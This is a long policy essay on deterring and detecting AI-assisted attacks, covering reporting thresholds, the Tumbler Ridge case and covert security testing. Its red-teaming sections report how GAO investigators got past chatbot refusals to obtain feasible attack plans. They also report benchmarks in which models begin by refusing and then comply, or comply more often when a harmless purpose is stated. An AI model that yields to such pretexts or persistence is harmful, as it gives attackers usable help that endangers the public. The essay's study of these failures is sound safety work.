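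AI also removes some of the evidence that investigators have often used to identify hackers, such as their coding style, their mistakes in English or the tools they reuse. An AI agent can write clean code in any style, compose fluent messages in any language and rebuild a tool whenever someone recognizes it. If the attacker uses a hosted model, the company's logs may more than make up for this loss. But investigators get no such logs when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, and a list of everyone who downloaded the model would be nearly useless because it would include a huge number of innocent people.

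Someone with a private model may still have to rent servers, order DNA, buy chemicals or collect a ransom, all of which leave traces. But if the missing logs cut the chance of capture in the example from 50% to 25%, the punishment needed to deter the AI-assisted attacker doubles again, from 76 to 152. Courts can't raise punishments that much, so deterrence will have to depend more on making attacks fail as open-weight models become more capable.

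## Detecting and reporting: watching for attackers before they act

Naming an attacker afterwards may deter the next one, but it comes too late to help the victims. Governments would much rather notice plotters while they are still planning. If plotters expect to be noticed, some may give up before they start, which is the idea behind deterrence by detection.

The phrase "deterrence by detection" comes from military planning. *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) proposed keeping 92 American and allied surveillance drones over places such as the Taiwan Strait and the Baltic. It argued that China and Russia would be less likely to seize territory if they knew that someone was always watching and could publicize what they did. Emily Harding objected in a 2021 CSIS piece that the idea lacked both the technical capability and a credible will to respond. Her second objection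 also applies to terrorists and criminals, who have little reason to fear surveillance if no one acts on it.

Drones can watch a strait almost constantly, but nobody can watch a whole population that closely. Defenders against private attackers usually watch only some of the places an attacker might go, and rely on the attacker not knowing which.

### Keeping attackers guessing

IFP illustrates this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. In the American cities that adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. In Mexico, thieves could learn which new Ford models carried the device. Thefts of those models fell by about half, but economists found that thieves offset almost a fifth of that drop by stealing the same models in states where the system didn't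 operate.

IFP's June 2026 field guide applies the idea to made-to-order DNA. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders, the screening always works, and an attacker can't tell which ones do. A single order escapes screening 20% of the time. If the attacker needs three orders from three different suppliers, all three escape only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, all three escape every time.

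IFP therefore wants "strategic ambiguity" as well as 80% coverage. It opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen, although such lists would reward careful suppliers. It prefers national mandates because an attacker then has to assume that any supplier in the country may be screening. The new American policy partly conflicts with this, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know who those suppliers are, and anyone else can then find out too. A supplier without a certificate may still screen, but an attacker can guess that it is less likely to.

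The 0.8% figure also assumes that the attacker gives up after one refusal. IFP's own model lets attackers try again, and it finds that patchy screening achieves almost nothing, while the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. (IFP describes 80% as a target and says that nothing special happens at exactly that level.) A simpler calculation shows why. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the supplier tells the police or the attacker loses heart. An attacker who needs one order and picks a supplier at random each time eventually gets it with probability

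(1 − c) / (1 − c + c × r)

| Share of suppliers that screen | Every refusal ends the attempt | Half of refusals do | One refusal in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 71% |

In the middle column, raising coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, while raising it from 50% to 80% halves the attacker's chances. Whether a refusal ends the attempt matters at least as much. In the bottom row, where coverage is 80%, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time if every refusal ends the attempt and 71% of the time if only one in ten does. Suppliers that refuse an order and tell nobody therefore lose most of the benefit of screening.

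Ambiguity works less well as a deterrent for AI. Users of a hosted model can't tell which conversations will lead a company to investigate, and companies have good reason to keep those details secret. But people know that nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a private computer. It is as if the DNA suppliers that don't screen orders were clearly labeled. Detection can still deter people who need a hosted model.

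### A million false alarms

DNA suppliers have a big advantage over AI companies because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to order part of the smallpox genome. Many people discuss murder with a chatbot for innocent reasons, such as writing a thriller, studying history, playing a game or venting.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 planners and about a million innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. If engineers cut the false flag rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the detector still flags about 10,000 innocent people, and only about 9% of its flags are correct. No known detector of violent intent is this accurate, and many plotters never mention their plans to a chatbot.

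The harm from a million false alarms depends on how each one is handled. If a trained reviewer spends ten minutes on each, that is a year's work for about 80 full-time employees, which a large AI company can easily afford. If police spend ten hours on each, it is a year's work for 5,000 officers, and a million innocent people come under investigation.

Companies can therefore use several stages of review, each more expensive than the last. If reviewers escalate 90% of the real planners and dismiss 99% of the innocent people, the first review cuts the million false alarms to 10,000 and keeps 891 planners. A second review of the same quality leaves 100 innocent people and 802 planners. Real reviewers would do worse because their mistakes aren't independent of the software's. A novelist's convincing murder plot, for example, may fool both for the same reason.

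### Searching for patterns or following leads

After September 11, American officials hoped that computers could pick terrorists out of records of purchases, travel and phone calls. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that this would not work. Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialized in analyzing data about people, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

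They argue first that the software would have nothing to learn from. Card companies train fraud detectors on thousands of known frauds a year, but there are only one or two major terrorist attacks every few years, each of them different. Searching for unusual behavior doesn't solve this, because plotters can take care to act normally and innocent people are unusual in countless ways. Their second argument is about base rates. A system that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag about 3 million of the 300 million people then in the United States. Marketers accept error rates above 90% when they choose whom to write to because a wasted letter costs them only about a dollar.

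Their main example is Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint. Just after the attacks, he searched his records for people with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. The search produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure, since more than 99% of the names were wrong. That seems too harsh, because five in 1,200 is tens of thousands of times better than picking Americans at random, and the FBI could have checked 1,200 people. Their better objection is that Asher chose his criteria when the hijackers' identities and methods were already known. He also got his list by singling out Muslims, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.

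Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from people they already had reason to suspect. In January 2000, two of the 9/11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia that was under surveillance. The CIA learned that March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't tell the FBI. Al-Hazmi lived in San Diego under his own name and was listed in the phone book. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave the job to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Many of the other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or a credit card, so finding these two might have exposed the rest.

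Following leads makes a detector's alarms more reliable. If investigators apply the detector that was right once in a thousand alarms to 1,000 people with some connection to a known terrorist, ten of whom are plotting, it finds nearly all ten and wrongly flags about one other person. The same detector does better here because the lead has raised the base rate from one in a million to one in a hundred.

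Supporters of data mining have two reasonable replies. A text on the website of EFF, an American digital rights group, concedes that software will almost certainly never predict attacks. It suggests using software to look for more common activities, such as moving money or running front businesses, and then having analysts take over. Chatham House (2019) adds that accurate predictions could reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring. That second argument is good if officials would otherwise monitor more people, but weaker if they must first collect everybody's data to decide whom to monitor.

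The argument about patterns applies only partly to AI companies. A chatbot user may type what they intend to do, which no bank record would show. The companies also have many examples of computer crime to learn from, including the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned and then analyzed. Detecting hackers who use AI is therefore a lot like detecting card fraud, but companies trying to identify the next mass shooter still mostly face the problem that Jonas and Harper described.

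### What mass reporting produced after 2001

American banks already had to report suspicious transactions before September 11, but none had filed a report about any of the 19 hijackers, whose transactions looked ordinary. After the attacks, Congress and the Treasury extended the requirement to more kinds of businesses. Banks filed about 200,000 suspicious activity reports in 2001, and all covered businesses together filed about 4.6 million in 2023.

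The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks about their work against money laundering in 2017. The banks' systems had raised about 16 million alerts, from which staff produced some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, police followed up on 4% of the reports. If that share were typical, police would have followed up on about one alert in 600. The banks spent $2.4 billion that year on all their money-laundering controls.

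The 4% figure probably understates the reports' value, because police can search the reports without telling the bank. In a survey by Congress's auditors, more than 72% of investigators at six federal agencies said they had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. An investigator who has a person's name can search for past reports on them, even reports that nobody paid attention to when they arrived. Bank reporting seems to work better for following existing leads than for alerting police to new threats.

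Penalties have made banks' reports less reliable. A bank can face an enormous fine for failing to report a criminal but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so banks report when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" and showed in a model that raising fines can leave the police with less useful information. Customers are harmed too, since banks often close the accounts of people they have reported and are not allowed to tell them about the report.

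Reports from police and local officials did worse. After 2001, states and cities set up more than 70 fusion centers, offices where local police and federal agencies share intelligence. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee reviewed 610 draft reports from 13 months of the centers' work. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled nearly a third of them, and only 94 of those it published concerned terrorism. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop a plot. One cancelled draft was about a Muslim group's list of recommended books. The department replied that the inquiry was out of date and had overlooked the centers' other work, such as passing federal warnings to local police. Federal spending on the centers was too poorly recorded to judge their value for money, with the department's own estimates ranging from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

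The National Security Agency's telephone program collected records of most calls in the United States, though not their content. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The program identified one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A majority of the board also considered the program illegal. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

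This is some evidence against the view that following leads always works, because analysts could search the records only by starting from a suspicious number. But they could then follow calls up to three steps away from that number. If everyone calls 75 new people, one suspicious number leads to more than 420,000 others, and the original tip provides almost no information about any of them.

Large searches can also produce convincing mistakes. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a partial fingerprint through a database and matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed. Mayfield was a Muslim convert who had once represented a man convicted in a terrorism case, which made the FBI slower to reconsider when the Spanish police disagreed. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish identified someone else, and the government later paid him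 $2 million. The search had looked for the most similar print among tens of millions, so it was always likely to find a very similar one from an innocent person.

In 2002, the United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found that American officials had very likely relied on inaccurate information from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force that would now receive reports from AI companies.

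### How AI companies decide whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the kind of staged process the base-rate example calls for. Software scans what users write and do. Trained staff then examine flagged accounts in context, including earlier conversations, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI tells the police only if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, and it tells no one but the user about most bans for violence.

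By its own later standards, the company got that last step wrong with a user in British Columbia. According to DW, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home on February 10, 2026, then shot dead five children and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

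OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company banned the account but didn't report it. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, according to O'Leary (2026).

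O'Leary wrote in the letter that the company has since loosened its reporting criteria, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI had begun these changes several months before the letter, so it may have adopted the new criteria before the shooting without applying them to accounts it had already banned. In March, Canada's AI minister asked for a retrospective review of this kind and for Canadian experts to help assess high-risk cases, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026).

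Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have visited, found no crime and left. They might also have asked about weapons in the home. Judging the original decision fairly would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things that June and harmed nobody. Without that number, the case has the same hindsight problem as Asher's list of 1,200 names.

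The ban is easier to criticize because it showed the user that the company had noticed her, left her free to open another account and gave the police no information. In the DNA table, this is close to a refusal with no consequences. A ban alone makes sense for someone who wants help forging a document, but much less sense for someone the staff think might kill people.

### Proposals for a duty to report

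British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California federal court on September 21, 2026, to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court and notes that no judge has yet tested its claims. OpenAI wants to defend the cases in British Columbia. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

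The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had talked of killing a young woman and later did. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient, and the one in *Tarasoff* could work out who the victim would be, whereas an AI company has a billion users and often no named victim. The duty may also have backfired. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one statistical study, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

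Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Companies would have to publish their safety policies, but the bill doesn't require them to report anyone to the police. Penalties could reach 3% of global revenue, or 5% for the most serious offences. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

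Giansante thinks Parliament should go further. She argues that banks and health professionals have legal duties to report, and that AI companies shouldn't set their own thresholds when they face no consequences for getting them wrong. Her complaint about accountability is fair, but the record of bank reporting shows what can go wrong if the law punishes only failures to report.

Another model is the American law on child sexual abuse images, which requires companies to report images they find but not to search for them, partly because a company that searched on the government's orders might need a warrant. Companies made more than 36 million reports in 2023, and researchers at Stanford found that police struggled to tell which ones mattered. Those reports at least concern material that is illegal in itself, while conversations about violence are usually legal.

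### Where to set the threshold

The choice of threshold matters more than whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory. The hypothetical results below compare three possible rules applied to the same billion users and 1,000 planners. All the numbers are invented.

| When the company tells the police | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user describes a target, means and timing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
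| Reviewers see a credible risk, even if details are missing | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| The user states any intention to hurt someone | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the first rule to the second finds 400 more planners, with about 25 more innocent people reported for each additional planner found. Moving from the second to the third also finds 400 more, but with nearly 2,500 more innocent people reported for each. The second rule is roughly the one OpenAI now uses, and on these numbers it looks like the best of the three, provided that police first respond with a background check or a conversation instead of an armed raid. The third resembles the trigger in Bill C-34, which is reasonable there because the bill sends the user to a counselor.

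A reporting rule that requires imminent harm suits shootings better than slower plots. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would spend most of that time far from ready to use it. For weapons that could kill thousands, it makes more sense to report a credible attempt at any stage and accept more mistaken reports.

### The privacy objection

Luke Neilson, vice president of a Canadian legal group campaigning against Bill C-34, argues against the bill's AI provisions in an *Epoch Times* article. He says a company can't find the few conversations the bill covers without examining a vast number of lawful ones, and that users who know this will avoid asking about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. He also expects companies to send the police anything doubtful, because their duties are unclear and the fines are heavy. The police would then receive private conversations that they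 normally need a judge's permission to obtain, even though Canada's Supreme Court recognizes that people can expect privacy in messages a company stores.

Neilson could have gone further. There is some evidence for the worry about self-censorship, since views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by a fifth or more after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and someone with violent thoughts who stops talking about them loses a chance of being talked out of them. Mistaken reports can be hard to undo. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father over photographs of his son that he had taken for a doctor, and it refused to restore his account even after the police cleared him. According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because it can be distressing when police turn up at a user's door. Governments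 may later widen the list of reportable subjects, and some would start with dissent. The most careful plotters can avoid monitoring by moving to open-weight models, while everyone else remains under observation.

Some of this overstates what the Canadian bill does. The law firm Osler, in *Bill C-34 at a glance*, reads the bill as creating no general duty to search for harmful content. Software could also interrupt a conversation without any person reading it. The chatbot has to process each message anyway, so the main loss of privacy comes when an employee or a police officer sees the message.

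The objection is very persuasive against a low reporting threshold with heavy fines for failing to report. It is much less persuasive when trained reviewers have already read a conversation and believe the user may kill someone, because staying silent then protects little privacy and may lead to deaths. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) describes the constitutional test for searches as whether they intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A duty to report could meet that standard more easily if it covered only threats to life, protected companies that made honest mistakes about whether to report someone, and required all companies to publish how many people they reported and how many of the reports proved useful.

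### Sharing among AI companies

Attackers can use several companies' models, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of a plot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and gives this as a reason for publishing its findings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest American developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing is useful against the hacking groups that Hutchins and colleagues studied, because defenders learn more from seeing many attempts together.

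Sharing information about attackers' methods is fairly uncontroversial. If one company finds that criminals are disguising a certain kind of request, the others can look for the same disguise without learning anyone's name. Sharing names would do more to stop someone who opens an account elsewhere after a ban, but it would also spread mistakes. A novelist wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major model, which may soon be as serious as losing a bank account.

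American law allows two kinds of information sharing about bank customers. Banks may tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism, with protection from lawsuits. Investigators can also send banks the names of specific suspects, and the banks check for matching accounts. The second kind would suit AI companies better, because it begins with a lead and would not involve most users. Any permanent list of banned users would need an appeals process from the start. The United States ran its no-fly list for more than a decade before a federal court ruled, in 2014, that people on it had no adequate way to challenge their inclusion.

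## Covert tests and red-teaming

If an AI company's reviewers find no plotters for a month, the company can't tell whether there were none or the reviewers missed them. One way to find out is to send in a fake plotter and see whether anyone notices. Security agencies have done this at airports, nuclear plants and government offices for decades, and US investigators tested four chatbots this way in 2026. People usually call this red-teaming, but they also use the term for at least two other practices.

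### Three practices with one name

Within days of September 11, CIA director George Tenet set up a small group called the Red Cell to challenge what the agency's other analysts believed. Its members wrote short papers, often from a viewpoint the analysts hadn't considered. In one from 2010, which WikiLeaks published, the group considered how other countries might treat the United States if they saw it as an exporter of terrorism. A paper like this has no pass or fail result, because it works by making a senior official less sure of something false, and often nobody will know whether it did.

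The hunt for Osama bin Laden is a clearer example. In early 2011 some CIA analysts were almost certain that he was living in a particular house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A separate team at the National Counterterrorism Center went over the same evidence looking for other explanations, and its most doubtful member put the chance that he was there at about 40%. The center's director told President Obama that even 40% was far better than anything they'd had in ten years. Obama still ordered the raid, probably with a more realistic idea of how likely it was that bin Laden wasn't there.

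Other red teams choose a particular kind of attacker, such as a bomber or a foreign intelligence service, and try to do what that attacker would do against the real defenses. The results are concrete, showing whether the team got in and whether the guards noticed.

AI companies mostly use "red-teaming" to mean asking a model questions it shouldn't answer. According to an earlier report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, red-teaming in cybersecurity generally means imitating an adversary, while for AI models it is closer to checking a system for weak points. This probing is useful because developers can train the model not to repeat any harmful answers they find. But it doesn't test the staff who review flagged accounts, and the people asking the questions usually have no use for the answers.

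Each practice can miss problems that the others would catch. For example, test orders can show whether DNA suppliers follow the 2010 screening guidance, but people will ask whether it should still exempt short fragments only if someone doubts its assumption about attackers' skill.

### Airports before and after 2001

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed a red team to stage realistic mock attacks on airport security. In the FAA's ordinary tests, which were easier, inspectors carried standard test objects through checkpoints, and screeners still missed 13% of them in 1978 and 20% in 1987. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the red team's leaders, later told the 9/11 Commission that his team had beaten security up to 90% of the time. He said that managers had told the team not to write up some of its findings and not to return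 to the worst airports to check for improvement, and that the FAA eventually began to warn airports before the tests.

Dzakovic filed a whistleblower complaint after the attacks. Investigators didn't confirm his charge of a deliberate cover-up, but they concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and that this had put the public in danger.

Heeding the red team probably would not have prevented September 11. The rules at the time let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches, so the hijackers could have boarded even if the screeners had made no mistakes. The red team had tested whether screeners could find guns and bombs. Someone doing the Red Cell's job might have asked what a hijacker could do with the items the rules allowed.

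In the best-known later tests, after the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had taken over the checkpoints, undercover staff of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to carry fake explosives and banned weapons through them. ABC News reported in June 2015 that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. That sample puts the true success rate between about 88% and 99%. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head the day the report came out and ordered retraining for every screener. The inspector general told Congress that equipment, procedures and people had all failed. When his staff tried again in 2017, they reportedly still succeeded about 80% of the time.

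A terrorist's chance of success was lower than 96%, however, because the testers started at the last step, already holding a convincing fake bomb. In the ten-step example, a plotter with a 96% chance at the checkpoint and a 50% chance at each of the other nine steps would succeed about 0.2% of the time. Nobody bombed an American airliner in the years after the 2015 tests, probably more because few people tried than because the checkpoints were effective.

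Screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard, had volunteers look for weapons and tools in simulated bag X-rays. They missed 7% when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. To counter this, airport software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Reviewers at AI companies face the same problem, since nearly everyone they look at is innocent. A company could add invented plotters to their queue. If it planted 50 and the reviewers escalated 40, it would know that they catch roughly two thirds to nine tenths of similar cases. Most companies have published less than that about their reviewers' accuracy.

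### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have the most formal version of these tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attack that owners of commercial reactors must be able to defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The number of attackers and the exact weapons are secret.

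Teams of mock attackers try to reach equipment whose loss could melt a nuclear plant's reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides fire lasers instead of bullets. In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. A 2005 law required an exercise at every plant at least once every three years. It also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make sure that owners corrected serious defects and to deal with conflicts of interest. In 2004 the industry had hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants.

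The exercises are announced in advance, because a surprise assault on people with loaded rifles could get someone killed. Advance notice can make the results less reliable. In a 2003 exercise at Y-12, a government plant in Tennessee that makes parts for nuclear weapons, the guards beat mock attackers who had been predicted to win in computer simulations. Investigators found that two of the guards' colleagues had been able to look at the simulations beforehand. In 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences at night and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium.

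One weakness of a design basis threat is that the people who must pay for the defenses can influence what it includes. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, and that the changes seemed to reflect what plants could reasonably be expected to defend against as well as what terrorists might do. The NRC also decided that plants didn't have to stop a hijacked airliner, leaving that to the government. These may be sensible decisions about who should pay for what, but they mean that a plant that passes a test has shown only that it can defeat the kind of attack the design basis threat describes.

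### Government networks and DNA suppliers

In 2023, CISA, the agency that protects American civilian government networks, spent about five months posing as a foreign state's hackers inside a large federal organization. It told only a few trusted people there. The red team took over the main network and used it to reach another agency, and the defenders never noticed. One afternoon, a fault in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes of traffic over the network without setting off an alarm. The team later imitated clumsier attackers to get the defenders' attention, but that failed too.

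The next three months may have been more valuable, when the red team worked with the defenders on better ways to detect intruders. The team had left all the records of its activity in place so that the defenders could trace what it had done. It had also told its contacts about one serious unpatched flaw as soon as it got in, but the organization still took more than two weeks to install the available patch.

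In August 2026, CISA released an account of two further exercises, one at a government agency and the other at a water utility, without naming either. Cybersecurity Dive reports that alarms went off at Organization A, but the analysts didn't act on them. The software had rated those alarms low or medium severity, and false alarms, some rated high, were already overwhelming the staff. The organization also had several security teams that didn't talk to one another. Organization B's defenders quickly caught the first break-in and isolated the affected machines, although the red team later got into its cloud services through a badly protected account. Two cases can't prove what made the difference, but they fit the lesson from terrorism that alarms do little good if staff have learned to ignore them.

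In 2023, MIT researchers ran the equivalent test in biology. With the FBI's approval, they ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, using simple disguises, and 36 of the suppliers sent what they ordered. The pieces were harmless separately, and the researchers didn't build the virus, but the result is strong evidence that voluntary screening was easy to get around. Under the policy of November 2026, NIST will repeat this kind of test on certified suppliers.

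GAO has run such tests for years. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and within 28 days got a real NRC licence to buy radioactive material. The NRC then tightened its checks on applicants. GAO tried again with three more invented companies and reported in 2016 that only one had got a licence. The tighter checks had helped but still weren't good enough, and GAO needed both rounds of testing to find that out.

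### Four chatbots and twelve hours

In spring 2026, GAO tested the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the power grid (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). The investigators posed as ordinary users (Meyer, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, 2026).

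Every platform's safeguards triggered, refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past them with well-known techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's published summary, *Artificial Intelligence*. Two plans were for bombs and two for attacks on the grid. GAO checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, and judged all four feasible. It also noted that the information wasn't new. But the platforms turned it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

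GAO ran the test only once on each of the four platforms, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded. If such attempts worked only half the time, the chance of that would be one in sixteen. So the safeguards of leading chatbots probably fail at least fairly often against persistent people who know the common techniques, but the results don't show how the four platforms rank. GAO didn't publish which platform produced which plan, and it redacted details that might help an attacker.

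GAO gave its findings to companies that asked for them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI told GAO that they test their systems continually, rely on several layers of security, and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Their reply may well be true, but it can't be checked against a test from April. In an earlier investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, eight of ten chatbots helped supposed teenagers plan attacks. Google and OpenAI also responded to that investigation by pointing to newer models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

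Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO study, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans an early hearing on AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Hassan said that if Congress doesn't act, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. She may be right, but GAO's test can't support that prediction because it didn't measure how many people want to try.

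### A third, three in five, or all of them

GAO's investigators kept trying until they succeeded, whereas Tech Against Terrorism, the London nonprofit that linked ChatGPT to the Delhi bombing, asked each question once and graded the first answer. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from July 1, gives the results of putting almost 2,500 such questions to 27 models. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the requests, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

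The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organization's list, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account from the benchmark's director. The researchers wrote three versions of each request, stating a harmful purpose, a harmless purpose or none. Changing only the purpose from harmful to harmless raised compliance from 17% to 42%. This is partly appropriate, since most people who give a harmless reason are telling the truth, but it also means that refusal often depends on attackers being honest about their purpose.

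The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting guns. The low refusal rate for knives probably matters little, because a stabbing takes little expertise. The low rate for chemical weapons is much more worrying, because Aum Shinrikyo carried out attacks with sarin after its biological program failed.

That October, news reports gave quite different figures, mostly because they were counting something else. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Tech Against Terrorism had by then tested more than 130 models and that three in five failed. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reported that every model stripped of its safeguards failed. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili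 testleri geçemedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, combined the two findings and reported that three in five of the stripped models had failed.

| Figure | What it counts | Round |
|---|---|---|
| About a third | Answers that gave usable help | July, 27 models |
| 43% | Answers that weren't full refusals | July, 27 models |
| 89% and 100% | Requests that two stripped models complied with | July |
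| Three in five | Models that failed | October, more than 130 models |
| All | Stripped models that failed | October |

A model failed in October if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. A model that gives such an answer to 1% of dangerous requests has a 63% chance of failing a test that includes 100 of them. This strict standard is reasonable when one answer could contribute to many deaths, but "three in five models failed" doesn't mean that models help with three in five requests.

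The July figure also isn't what a typical user would get. Only four of the 27 models were hosted, and the average counted a little-used open-weight model as much as ChatGPT. It also included the two stripped models. If each model got the same number of questions and nearly everything the stripped ones wrote was usable, leaving them out would lower the average from 33% to about 28%. On the other hand, the researchers asked each question only once, and GAO's experience suggests that asking again makes a big difference.

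### What a broken safeguard proves

GAO proved that the safeguards on four leading chatbots can fail, even against someone with no secret techniques. A company can't dismiss this finding by pointing out that its chatbot refuses most requests. A test in which every attack fails proves less, because if an attack works 5% of the time, testers who try it 20 times have more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it work.

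Neither GAO nor Tech Against Terrorism measured uplift. GAO's "weeks or months" is a judgment about how long the work would otherwise take. GAO could have asked a second team to plan the same attacks with only a search engine, then had the bomb squad commander grade both sets of plans without knowing which was which. Tech Against Terrorism came closer by using software to run equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found, and nine of those gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. But this test compares only written information, not what people could do with it, and Aum's scientists struggled even though they had plenty of good written information.

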